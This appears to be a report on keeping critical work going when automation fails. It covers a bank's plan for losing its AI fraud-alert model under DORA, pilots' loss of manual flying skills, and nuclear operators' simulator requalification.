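Most losses come with more warning than this or end sooner. Developers routinely retire old models. OpenAI gave three months' notice before removing GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July 2025, and Anthropic gave about six months' notice before retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. Staff who use a consumer app may get no notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying users after they complained.

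Outages come without notice but usually last only hours. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages of this kind in September 2026, a bank with a working reduced-capacity mode could have relied on it until service returned. Starting to replace the supplier would have been a mistake, because service was due back by the afternoon.

Supervisors' figures show that suppliers cause a good deal of disruption, though the figures cover technology suppliers in general, not AI suppliers specifically. The first annual summary of incidents under DORA attributed a third of ICT failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The European Central Bank found that around one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside provider, and that malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major incidents (EconoTimes, 2026,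 *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*).

Banks need a different plan for AI-assisted cyber-attacks. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on big technology companies' poor patching. A bank that only loses a supplier still has sound systems and data that its staff can work from. In an attack, it may have to disconnect a supplier that still works, and it may no longer trust its own records. Staff who can sort alerts manually using good records may not be able to do so if an attacker has altered those records.

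### Mapping the dependencies

A hypothetical bank's older software flags 4,000 payments a day as possible fraud and holds them. An external language model reads each alert and gives it a risk score. On a typical day, the bank releases 3,400 payments based on these scores and leaves 600 for analysts. Twenty analysts work each day, and each can investigate 30 alerts. Under the bank's impact tolerance, no payment may be held for more than 24 hours.

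The bank first has to find out whose model it uses. Its contract may be with a software company that rents the model from a developer, which in turn runs it on somebody else's cloud. Article 29 of DORA requires firms to consider whether a supplier is hard to replace and whether several suppliers are closely connected. The bank can do this by listing what lies beneath each possible substitute:

| Option | Model | Where it runs | If model X is withdrawn | If cloud 1 fails |
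|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present service | X | Cloud 1 | Fails | Fails |
| Second software company | X | Cloud 2 | Fails | Works |
| Third software company | Y | Cloud 1 | Works | Fails |
| Model the bank has downloaded | Z | Bank's own machines | Works | Works |

A bank can easily mistake a second software company for a backup, because it has a different name, contract and cloud, even though it may supply the same model. Fable 5 was available from Anthropic directly, from Amazon Web Services and from Microsoft Foundry on the day of its release, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). A bank with contracts for it at two of these sellers would still have depended on a single model.

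The downloaded model is the most independent option, since no developer can switch it off remotely. But the bank would need machines to run it and people who can maintain it, and it might sort alerts less accurately. The map should also record the country whose government could order each supplier to stop.

### Setting the triggers

The bank needs to decide separately when to start working by hand and when to leave the supplier. It switches to manual work, at reduced capacity, if the model has not responded for two hours. It starts the exit if the supplier becomes insolvent, receives a government order to stop, or cannot give a credible date for restoring service within a day. The decisions are separate because an afternoon of manual work is easy to reverse, while moving to another supplier commits the bank to weeks of testing.

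A third trigger covers a model that has changed without notice. Each morning the bank resubmits 200 old alerts and investigates if more than six decisions have changed. If the new decisions are worse, the bank can treat the model as lost even though the service is running normally.

The announcement of a retirement starts a planned exit, which can follow the same steps at a more comfortable pace.

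### Comparing the exit with the impact tolerance

After a sudden loss, the technical work depends heavily on what the bank did beforehand. These times are invented, but they show the proportions:

| Step | No preparation | Substitute prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a supplier and sign a contract | 10 days | Already done |
| Transfer data, prompts and connections | 5 days | 1 day |
| Retest the substitute and reset its thresholds | 10 days | 3 days |
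| Run it alongside the analysts | 10 days | 5 days |
| Switch over in stages | 3 days | 1 day |
| Total | 38 days | 10 days |

Even the prepared exit takes ten times as long as the 24-hour tolerance. A bank could cut the testing, but it would then be trusting an unfamiliar model with its customers' money. People have to keep payments moving until the substitute model is ready.

Suppose the bank needs two hours to confirm the loss and four more to switch on fixed rules and brief its analysts. The rules release small payments to accounts the customer has paid before, which clears 2,400 alerts a day and leaves 1,600 for people to check. With a shorter check, each analyst can handle 40 alerts a day instead of 30, so the usual twenty analysts can clear 800.

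Alerts now arrive twice as fast as the analysts can clear them. If both the alerts and the work are spread evenly over the day, and analysts take the oldest alert first, an alert that arrives *t* hours after the loss has to wait:

wait = 6 + t hours

An alert that arrives at hour 18 therefore waits exactly 24 hours, and the bank exceeds its tolerance from hour 42. An exit plan fails before the end of the second day if it provides for a new model in ten days but not for anyone to sort alerts until then.

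If twenty more trained people start at hour 24, the team can clear 1,600 alerts a day and keep up. About 1,000 alerts are already waiting by then, so payments stay on hold for about 15 hours, which is slow but within the tolerance. The bank needs the extra people for nine days if it has prepared a substitute and 37 days if it hasn't:

20 people × 9 days = 180 working days

20 people × 37 days = 740 working days

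Preparation thus saves 560 days of work by people who have other jobs. It also makes the plan more believable, because a bank may be able to borrow twenty people from other departments for a week and a half but is unlikely to be able to borrow them for more than a month.

The bank could instead hire the extra analysts from an outside firm, but that firm would be another supplier to manage. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) describes European guidelines, published in September 2026, for suppliers of services other than ICT. The firm would also have to provide, within a day, analysts who already know how the bank's customers pay and how fraudsters deceive them. If several banks lost the same model, they would all turn to the same firm for analysts.

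### Why a substitute model needs retesting

When a bank replaces one model with another, it has to find out whether the new answers are good enough, because two models can give different answers to the same alert without either being broken. When a bank moves a database, by contrast, the same query should return the same record afterwards, so staff can count the records, compare the two copies and correct any differences.

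A bank that loses its AI supplier can transfer its prompts (the written instructions it gives the model with each alert), the worked examples in them, its old alerts and its records of past decisions. The prompts will probably need rewriting, because staff will have adjusted them over months to correct the first model's particular mistakes. If the bank had the supplier train a special version of the model, that version will probably stay with the supplier. DORA's clause on returning data would not ordinarily give the bank a right to the model.

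Thresholds cause trouble too. Suppose the bank releases any payment that the model scores below 20 out of 100. The substitute also gives scores out of 100, but a score of 15 from one model need not mean the same as 15 from the other. The bank tries the substitute on 10,000 old alerts, of which 200 were fraud:

| Model and rule | Payments released | Frauds among them | Alerts left for analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
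| Old model, release below 20 | 8,500 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Substitute, release below 20 | 9,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Substitute, release below 12 | 8,000 | 10 | 2,000 |

With the threshold unchanged, the substitute releases three times as many frauds, but it can look like an improvement because it gives analysts a third less work. Lowering the threshold to 12 restores the old level of safety but gives analysts a third more work than before. At 4,000 alerts a day, they would receive 800 instead of 600. Even after replacing the supplier, the bank would therefore need 27 analysts on duty instead of 20.

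The bank can make this comparison only if it saved the old model's scores, since it cannot run a withdrawn model on the alerts again. Even then, the old records make the model look better than it was, because analysts investigated the payments it held, but the bank learned of fraud among the payments it released only if a customer complained.

### Parallel running and the return

In a planned exit, the old and new models can score the same alerts for a few weeks while staff study the disagreements. After a sudden loss, the old model is gone, so the substitute has to run alongside the manual team instead. In five days the analysts make 8,000 decisions that the bank can compare with the substitute's scores. Poorly trained analysts would therefore both handle alerts badly and give the bank an unreliable standard for judging the substitute.

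The analysts do not see the payments that the fixed rules release. To check the substitute on those too, the bank could have people review a random 100 a day, which would require two or three more analysts. Five days is also too short to learn about frauds that customers notice only on their next statement. The bank would be wise to begin with a cautious threshold and give the substitute a tenth of the alerts, then half, then all.

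The original supplier may restore its model during this work, but the bank shouldn't count on getting the same model back. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 before restoring it, and within days some users reported that it performed worse. The bank should run the restored model through the same test of 10,000 alerts before relying on it again. It should also keep the substitute's contract and prompts, since it has already paid to set them up.

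### Whether a full exit is realistic

Some bankers and suppliers regard a complete exit from a major technology provider as close to impossible, with some reason. A bank may have built dozens of services on one cloud, and keeping a second copy of everything would be very expensive. The PRA warns that an exit test can itself create operational risks such as data theft. It also accepts that the UK branches of foreign banks may have few alternatives to services from their own group, and it concedes, with the phrase "as far as possible", that some plans will never be fully rehearsed.

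An untested exit plan is still poor protection. Orbiq's *Free DORA Exit Strategy Template (2026)* (2026) reports that early inspections led by the European Central Bank repeatedly found exit strategies that were too generic and untested. Orbiq has an interest in this finding because it offers a template meant to solve the problem, but a rule that requires a document for every contract could easily lead banks to write such plans.

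The objection is also stronger for a whole cloud than for a single model. Our imaginary bank does not have to move its accounts or payment system. It could send 200 alerts a day, a twentieth of the total, to the substitute for one week each quarter, while the present model still makes the decisions. Processing those 1,400 alerts would reveal an expired password, a prompt that no longer works or a threshold that has drifted, without putting any payment at risk. Declaring exit infeasible without trying such a test is premature.

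A single bank cannot test whether a substitute supplier could serve every bank that needs it. If fifty banks left the same developer in one week, its competitors might have to ration their service. The PRA considers it good practice for insurers that share a supplier to plan together for its failure, and sector-wide exercises could test for this kind of capacity shortage.

### Documents or trained people

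The rules are much more explicit about plans, contracts and computers than about people who can do the work. Article 13 of DORA requires all employees and senior managers to take courses in ICT security and digital resilience, at a level suited to their jobs, but an analyst could complete all of these courses without ever having sorted a fraud alert without a model's help.

The duty to test continuity plans has a similar gap. All but the smallest firms must include cyber-attacks and switches from main to backup computer systems in their tests. A bank could switch servers successfully every year without learning whether forty people can clear 1,600 alerts in a day. DORA also requires most firms to maintain spare ICT capacity with adequate resources, but it does not require them to maintain spare staff capacity.

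The PRA comes closer, because it expects a firm to work out what a stressed exit would involve and which skills it would need. Its examples of good practice include counting the extra staff. This still falls some way short of expecting the firm to keep people in practice.

Both sets of rules are concerned with outcomes, so they can fairly be read as already requiring a manual team. If payments must keep moving and only people can move them, the bank must have those people, whether or not an article mentions them. A supervisor could therefore ask who would start work at hour 24 and when each of them last sorted alerts without the model, but this check depends on the supervisor thinking to ask. A bank that plans to switch straight to another model can meet most of the written requirements without a manual team, and would discover that it needed one during the ten days before the new model was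 fit to use.

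## Keeping pilots able to fly by hand

Like the bank's analysts, airline pilots may have to do work that automation normally does. Researchers have tested what happens to pilots' skills when automation does most of the flying.

Four systems now do work that pilots once did. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle adjusts engine power. The flight director calculates and displays the control movements needed, so a pilot flying by hand can follow its cues. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg. Flying by hand from the basic instruments, without the flight director, is called flying on raw data.

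*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of pilot training by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, describes autopilots as following flight information that pilots program or upload. Most autopilots are not learned models, so the evidence from aviation is about people who stop doing a task themselves, and little of it bears on how learned models fail.

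### Control skills and cognitive skills

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them again after four months without flying. As Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, the pilots' control skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) survived well if they had learned them thoroughly, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. Cognitive skills include remembering procedures, keeping track of which steps remain, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising when something is wrong.

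Mengelkoch and colleagues concluded that pilots need only occasional practice to keep well-learned control skills, but must practise cognitive skills more often, however well they learned them. Casner and colleagues see the same reasoning in US rules. A pilot without passengers is allowed to fly by looking outside after almost two years without flying, but the limit is six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thought.

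Airline pilots fly constantly, but automation does much of the flying, and they are supposed to check what it does. When the flight computer calculates where to begin a descent, for example, the crew should make a rough calculation of their own. Pilots get some navigation practice this way, even without touching the controls, but only if they do the calculation instead of trusting the computer.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

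Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, including 623 in the past year. A second pilot in the simulator carried out tasks on request but gave no advice.

The pilots flew an arrival in three ways: with full automation, by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, and by hand on raw data. In the two manual conditions, they also flew an approach and a missed approach, in which the aircraft climbs away without landing. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went so far off course that the indicator reached the end of its scale.

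| Assignment | Errors with full automation | Errors by hand with flight director | Errors by hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival, speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival, altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach, line to the runway | Not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Approach, descent path | Not tested | 0% | 13% |
| Approach, speed | Not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Missed approach, course | Not tested | 6% | 13% |
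| Missed approach, speed | Not tested | 6% | 38% |

The differences during the arrival and approach were not statistically significant, though a real difference could easily go undetected in a study of 16 people. On the missed approach, which is much busier, pilots using raw data missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director.

Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the automation off, while 11 sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' control skills were somewhat rusty but mostly intact despite this lack of practice. That conclusion is fair for the arrival and approach but generous for the missed approach.

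### Losing track of the flight

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons and a paper chart. All 16 had learned this method in training, but none still practised it. They still knew how to use the equipment, since 15 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it.

The serious errors came later. Four pilots read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend. Four never set the final course to the runway, and ended up at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where they should have begun the missed approach. Another three announced that point at least three miles too early or too late. Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after it. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted. The others had mostly stopped using the chart to work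 out where they were and what came next, which the flight computer normally does for them.

The researchers also created three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of them:

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Pilots who cross-checked other instruments | Result | Pilots who diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 75% strayed from their altitude | 81% |
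| Heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 38% strayed from their heading | 56% |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning | 94% |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not use the working instruments to find out what. All five pilots who failed to cross-check the altimeter strayed from their altitude. The airspeed fault was harder because no instrument showed the correct airspeed. Fourteen pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots solved the problem after at most two stall warnings, and the rest had between four and 13.

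Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than other pilots on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

### What pilots think about while the automation flies

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with full automation, 11.7% when flying by hand with the flight director and 6.9% when flying on raw data. In the navigation test, the figure was 20% with the flight computer and 5% without it.

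Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually follow the flight keep their cognitive skills, while those who let their thoughts drift lose them.

This explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. With 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers had no earlier scores for the pilots, so they could measure how well the pilots performed but not how much skill they had lost. They also didn't test whether closer monitoring would help. They doubt that people can learn to monitor much better, which is a good reason to rely on practice instead.

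### Evidence that control skills fade too

Other studies are less reassuring about control skills. The inspector general's audit summarises a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which 30 experienced airline pilots flew on basic instruments. They needed a score of 4 out of 5 to meet the official standard, but their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. Yet 80% said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. If they did so with the flight director on, they were getting little practice at the skill the study tested.

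In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) had 66 Boeing 737 pilots fly an approach and missed approach in a simulator with one engine shut down, a crosswind and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. All of them had just passed their annual licence check, yet an examiner rated 22% as only tolerable, meaning not necessarily dangerous but not an example for others to follow.

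Ebbatson found that pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held their speed more steadily, with a correlation of 0.44 after he allowed for total flying hours. Total hours did not predict how well pilots flew. He compared recent practice with about 70 measures of performance and found 12 significant results, when about four would be expected by chance. He found six for manual flying over a whole career, which is weak evidence of any effect.

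*Flying the Needles* (2016) supports the finding about recent practice with a larger sample of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, flew raw-data approaches less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) also tested raw-data flying, with 57 Airbus pilots whose practice and training varied widely.

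None of these studies followed the same pilots over time. Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, which would produce the same correlation even if practice had no effect. This is less of a problem in the comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots, because the type of route largely determines how many landings they get.

*Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills* retested the same people over six months without practice, and their control skills decayed. But its 38 participants were beginners trained in a laboratory, so they had never reached the mastery that seems to protect experienced pilots from this decay.

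The disagreement is partly about what counts as an error. If a pilot made rough, frequent corrections but stayed within 10 knots of the assigned speed, Casner and colleagues would have recorded no error, while Ebbatson's measures would have detected the corrections. It probably takes a long time for pilots to lose the control skill they need for an ordinary approach, but they have less margin for error when an engine fails or they have to abandon a landing.

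### How far this applies to learned models

Much of the work that organisations now give to learned models is more like navigating a plane than steering it. A fraud analyst has to remember what to check, keep several facts in mind and recognise unusual patterns. If these skills fade the way pilots' cognitive skills do, they may not last as long without practice as pilots' manual flying skills. This is a prediction based on aviation, and confirming it would require testing AI users with the model switched off.

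The difference between following a flight and sitting through it may also matter in office work. An analyst is still practising when they judge an alert before seeing the model's score, but may not be if they read the score first and agree with it.

Skill loss is harder to measure in office work than in flying. An examiner can see at once how far a pilot has strayed from an assigned altitude, but the correct decision on a suspicious payment may not be known for weeks. The pilots in these studies had also learned to fly by hand before they came to depend on automation, whereas a new analyst may never have worked without a model. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines cut back early training in hand flying.

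### What is required and what is only advised

US law requires some practice, but most of the official encouragement to fly by hand is not binding.

| Measure | Authority | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days | US regulations | Yes |
| Certain manually flown manoeuvres in a simulator | US regulations | Yes |
| Hand-flying on ordinary flights, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival | US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | No |
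| Hand-flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights | European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | No |

The rule on landings is in the eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, and pilots may meet it in an approved simulator. Someone who hand-flies for five minutes in each take-off and landing combined could comply with 15 minutes of manual flying in three months. If pilots miss the deadline, they must requalify under a senior pilot's supervision, with a simulated engine failure on take-off and an approach in the lowest permitted visibility, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*

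The eCFR's *Pilots* lists the simulator manoeuvres, which include slow flight, an instrument departure and arrival, recovery from a bounced landing, and flying without a reliable airspeed reading. An unreliable airspeed reading is similar to the fault that Casner's pilots had trouble with. The list does not mention navigating without the flight computer, the task on which 15 of the 16 pilots made mistakes. The training applies to working pilots as well as new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

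The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular without the force of law, states that every pilot should be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, and that manual flying includes cognitive skills as well as control skills. EASA's bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (revised June 2025) is also only a recommendation. It reports that some European operators require full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height.

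Neither document sets a minimum number of hours of manual flying. The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Present evidence isn't enough to set a minimum. Ebbatson found that pilots with more recent practice flew better, but did not determine how much practice is enough.

### How an airline can organise practice

An airline first has to decide when hand-flying is suitable. The FAA and EASA list weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience among the factors, and the FAA adds fatigue and the condition of the aircraft. The FAA wants the captain to weigh these on each flight and discourages blanket rules such as a ban on hand-flying at night.

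Before switching off any automation, the two pilots should agree on what they will disconnect, when, and how they will reconnect it if the workload rises. The *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) from IATA, the airlines' international trade association, recommends this kind of briefing.

Pilots can then remove automation in steps. The FAA encourages practice with different combinations, which an airline could arrange in order of difficulty:

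| Step | Systems still on | What the pilot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autothrottle and flight director | Move the controls by following cues |
| 2 | Flight director | Manage engine power as well |
| 3 | Autothrottle | Scan the instruments and work out the control movements |
| 4 | Neither | Scan, steer and manage power together |
| 5, in a simulator | Neither, and no flight computer or map | Navigate as well |

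Casner and colleagues think following the flight director probably does too little to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp, so a programme that stops at the second step would leave out the most useful practice.

Navigation and failure recognition are best practised in a simulator. The FAA warns that many required exercises are so familiar that they may not reveal a pilot's true skill. It suggests adding unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control. Instructors could also disable the warnings, as Casner's team did, and change the fault each time so that pilots have to diagnose it rather than remember it from an earlier exercise. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain cognitive skills. If so, pilots could practise navigation more often than full-simulator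 time allows.

Airlines can check the results through flight-data monitoring, which uses recordings from ordinary flights. EASA recommends watching the number, size and pattern of deviations so that an airline can weigh the benefits of manual flying against its drawbacks. Suppose pilots stray from the target speed on 3% of hand-flown approaches and 1% of automatic ones. Some extra errors are to be expected during practice, so to judge whether practice is worthwhile, the airline also needs to know whether the 3% falls among pilots who practise regularly. If it stays the same after a year, they are taking extra risk for no visible gain.

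Airlines can also use the recordings to see who isn't practising. The pilots in Ebbatson's study had flown an average of three manual approaches in the past month, but individual totals ranged from none to ten. An airline could offer simulator time to anyone who has flown no raw-data approach in 90 days. This would avoid setting a quota for passenger flights, where a pilot who is short of the quota might be tempted to practise in poor conditions.

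### Where practice lapses

In its 2016 audit, the Office of Inspector General examined nine randomly selected US airlines and found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but there was no industry-wide analysis to confirm it. Only two of the nine airlines analysed their own data on autopilot use. None of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed specified how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand.

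Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so in practice the policy came close to a ban on hand-flying.

Pilots could also pass tests without showing how well they flew by hand. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA said most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring, although pilots spent most of a flight monitoring.

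Long-haul pilots have few chances to practise even if their airline encourages it. If pilots share landings equally, a long-haul pilot who makes four flights a month in a crew of four gets one landing a month, or three in 90 days, which is exactly the legal minimum. A short-haul pilot who flies 40 legs a month in a crew of two gets 20 a month. *Flying* describes simulator sessions to renew landing experience as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights. *Flying the Needles* recommends extra training for long-haul crews, or rosters that also give them short-haul flights.

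Company policy is still a barrier to manual flying in many places. IATA's survey was answered by 5,650 pilots worldwide. About 57% of those in Europe who answered the question said their airline supported manual flying without limits, compared with 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. Of the 3,113 who said how often they flew approaches with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off, 53% answered never. The respondents were not a representative sample, and only 4% of those who gave a region were based in North America, so the survey is weak evidence about the airlines that the auditors visited.

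Some respondents also feared punishment. They said that managers used flight data against pilots who made errors while flying by hand, even where the manuals encouraged hand flying. Pilots who fear this have good reason to leave the autopilot on, so monitoring that was meant to support manual flying can discourage it. IATA recommends that airlines monitor manual flying without punishing anyone.

### What has changed since the audit

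The auditors recommended that the FAA define measures for training and evaluating pilots' monitoring, and set standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice. The FAA only partly agreed with the first recommendation. It accepted the second but said its 2013 training rule already covered it. The auditors were not satisfied and left both recommendations open.

The FAA later required US airlines to add the manually flown simulator manoeuvres by 12 March 2019, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

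The FAA has also made its advice more specific. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, a 2017 FAA safety alert, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions permit. The 2022 circular repeated this and added guidance on monitoring, unexpected simulator exercises and practice for relief pilots. It also recommended that airlines train instructors to assess monitoring.

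These documents address much of what the auditors criticised, but neither requires an airline to record how often each pilot flies by hand. An airline could therefore complete the required simulator training and still not know which of its pilots had gone months without flying a raw-data approach.

### Practising with passengers on board

EASA and the FAA disagree about how much pilots should practise hand-flying on passenger flights. The FAA wants airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly the entire departure and arrival at least periodically, and potentially the whole flight. EASA responded to this advice in a bulletin, saying that operators should first carefully assess the conditions in which pilots may practise on commercial flights.

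An accident that British investigators reported in 2002 supports EASA's caution. As Ebbatson recounts, the crew of an Airbus A321 returning to Nottingham East Midlands chose to fly the approach by hand in fairly good weather. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director gave no guidance to descend. When they noticed they were slightly too high, they switched the flight director off and continued on raw data. The pilot could not hold the aircraft steady and let the speed fall too far, and the tail struck the runway. The investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named the pilot's inadequate manual skill as a significant contributing factor.

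The same accident can also support the case for more practice, since the pilot might have coped with such a small error if he had flown on raw data more often. But the crew switched off the flight director after the approach had begun to go wrong, which was a poor way to get that practice. A briefing to reconnect the automation or abandon the approach at the first deviation would have reduced the risk without forbidding hand-flying.

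Simulators avoid the danger to passengers, but pilots probably perform better in them than in real flights, as Ebbatson points out. His results also suggest, but don't prove, that a month without practice is enough to make speed control worse. If so, a simulator session once or twice a year will not prevent the decline, and an airline that follows EASA's caution by restricting practice on passenger flights would need to give its pilots far more simulator time.

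## Training nuclear operators on simulators

Reactor operators rehearse emergencies such as a burst coolant pipe on simulators, because they cannot practise them on a working plant and most will never see a serious accident. Airline pilots, by contrast, can practise flying by hand on ordinary flights.

NRC (1999) describes a 1976 licensing process in which applicants started up the real reactor, not a simulator. This showed how they handled a routine operation but not an emergency. In 1987, the NRC gave plants until May 1991 to have a simulation facility for operating tests and retraining. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations*, an unofficial working draft from 2022, recounts this history and gives an older count of 72 full simulators serving about 4,500 licensed operators at 104 commercial reactors.

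Crews can also rehearse an emergency at the real control panel, but that only requires them to discuss what they would do, while a simulator tests whether they can do it in time.

### The two-year cycle

Part 55 of the NRC's regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, sets the requirements for US operators. An operator's licence lets its holder work the controls of a particular plant, and a senior operator's licence also lets them direct others. Licences last six years but end sooner if the holder leaves the company. Throughout that time, holders follow a requalification programme in rounds of no more than 24 months, each promptly followed by the next.

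| Requirement | How often |
|---|---|
| Operating test | Every calendar year |
| Comprehensive written examination | Once in each round of up to 24 months |
| 12 operations and emergencies, including start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power | Every year |
| 15 others, including control rods that will not move and a fault in an automatic control system | Every two years |
| Work on shift | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter |
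| Medical examination | Every two years |

The full list of 27 operations and emergencies appears on FindLaw, a legal reference site. Operators can perform them at the plant or on a simulator, and senior operators get credit for directing them. The NRC may instead approve a plant's own programme, built on an analysis of what its operators do. The simulator must still be able to run every listed item that applies to the plant's design.

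A shift counts towards the quarterly requirement only if the operator fills a position that the plant must staff with a licensed person, so watching a colleague is not enough. An operator who falls short must work at least 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant and the required shift handovers, before resuming normal duties.

Seven 8-hour shifts a quarter come to 56 hours, far more than the few minutes of hand-flying that can keep an airline pilot legally current. Shifts keep operators familiar with the plant, but a quiet shift gives them little practice at emergencies, so they also need simulator training to stay able to respond when the plant fails. An organisation that copied only the shift requirement could end up with people who know their system well but have never had to take over from it.

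### An examination from start to finish

In January 2025, NRC inspectors began using a new edition of their procedure for checking these programmes, *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024). Under this procedure, each operator's annual operating test should include at least five separate tasks, including two in the simulator or control room and two elsewhere in the plant. In at least 40% of the tasks, the usual method should not work, so the operator has to use another. Each operator should also take part in at least two simulator scenarios with a crew.

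A scenario needs at least five malfunctions, including one after the crew has started its emergency procedures. It also needs at least two critical tasks, which are actions the crew must complete to keep the plant safe. This imaginary scenario would meet the minimum at a plant where hot reactor coolant flows through tubes in a steam generator:

| What the instructor causes | What the crew should do | What it tests |
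|---|---|---|
| A pressure sensor gives a wrong reading | Compare it with other sensors and control the pressure by hand | Response to an abnormal event |
| A cooling-water pump stops | Start the spare and check how long the plant may run without the first pump | Response to an abnormal event, and knowledge of operating limits |
| A steam-generator tube begins to leak | Start reducing power | Recognition of a developing fault |
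| The tube bursts | Shut down the reactor and isolate the damaged steam generator | Response to a major accident, with a critical task |
| An emergency cooling pump fails to start automatically | Start it by hand | A critical task after emergency procedures have begun |

The plant has to keep the scenario secret. It usually tests its crews in different weeks, and fewer than half of the events in one week's scenarios may repeat events from earlier weeks. Staff also keep people who have finished away from those still waiting. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* says that plants may not reuse a scenario the next day in initial licence examinations, even if applicants sign a confidentiality agreement.

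During the test, an instructor in a separate booth triggers each failure and responds to the crew's actions. Evaluators from the plant check whether people interpret the alarms correctly, follow the right procedure and act in time. They also judge how clearly the crew communicates and how well the supervisor directs it. Each event needs a written standard of performance, so two evaluators who see the same action should grade it the same way.

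The evaluators then pass or fail each individual and the crew as a whole. They grade both because a strong crew can hide a weak member, and five competent people can still work badly together. NRC inspectors who attend the test check whether they agree with the plant's decisions.

When a person or crew fails a test, the plant retrains and retests them, and may also take them off shift. The new test must be comparable to the one they failed, but each simulator event must differ enough from earlier ones to require a different response. This prevents a crew that failed to start the emergency pump from passing by memorising that one action.

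### What failure rates can reveal

After each round of tests, the NRC calculates two failure rates:

individual failure rate = people who failed any part ÷ people examined

crew failure rate = crews that failed in the simulator ÷ crews examined

Suppose a plant examines 60 people in six crews. If nine people and two crews fail, the individual failure rate is 15% and the crew failure rate is 33%. The NRC treats a rate above 20% as a performance deficiency, so this plant's crew results would count as one even though most individuals passed. A rate of 50% or more can lead to a wider inspection of the training programme. These thresholds are the regulator's warning signs and don't measure how often crews fail.

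With so few crews, chance has a large effect. If each of the six has a 10% chance of failing, the probability that at least two fail is:

1 − 0.9⁶ − (6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵) = 0.11

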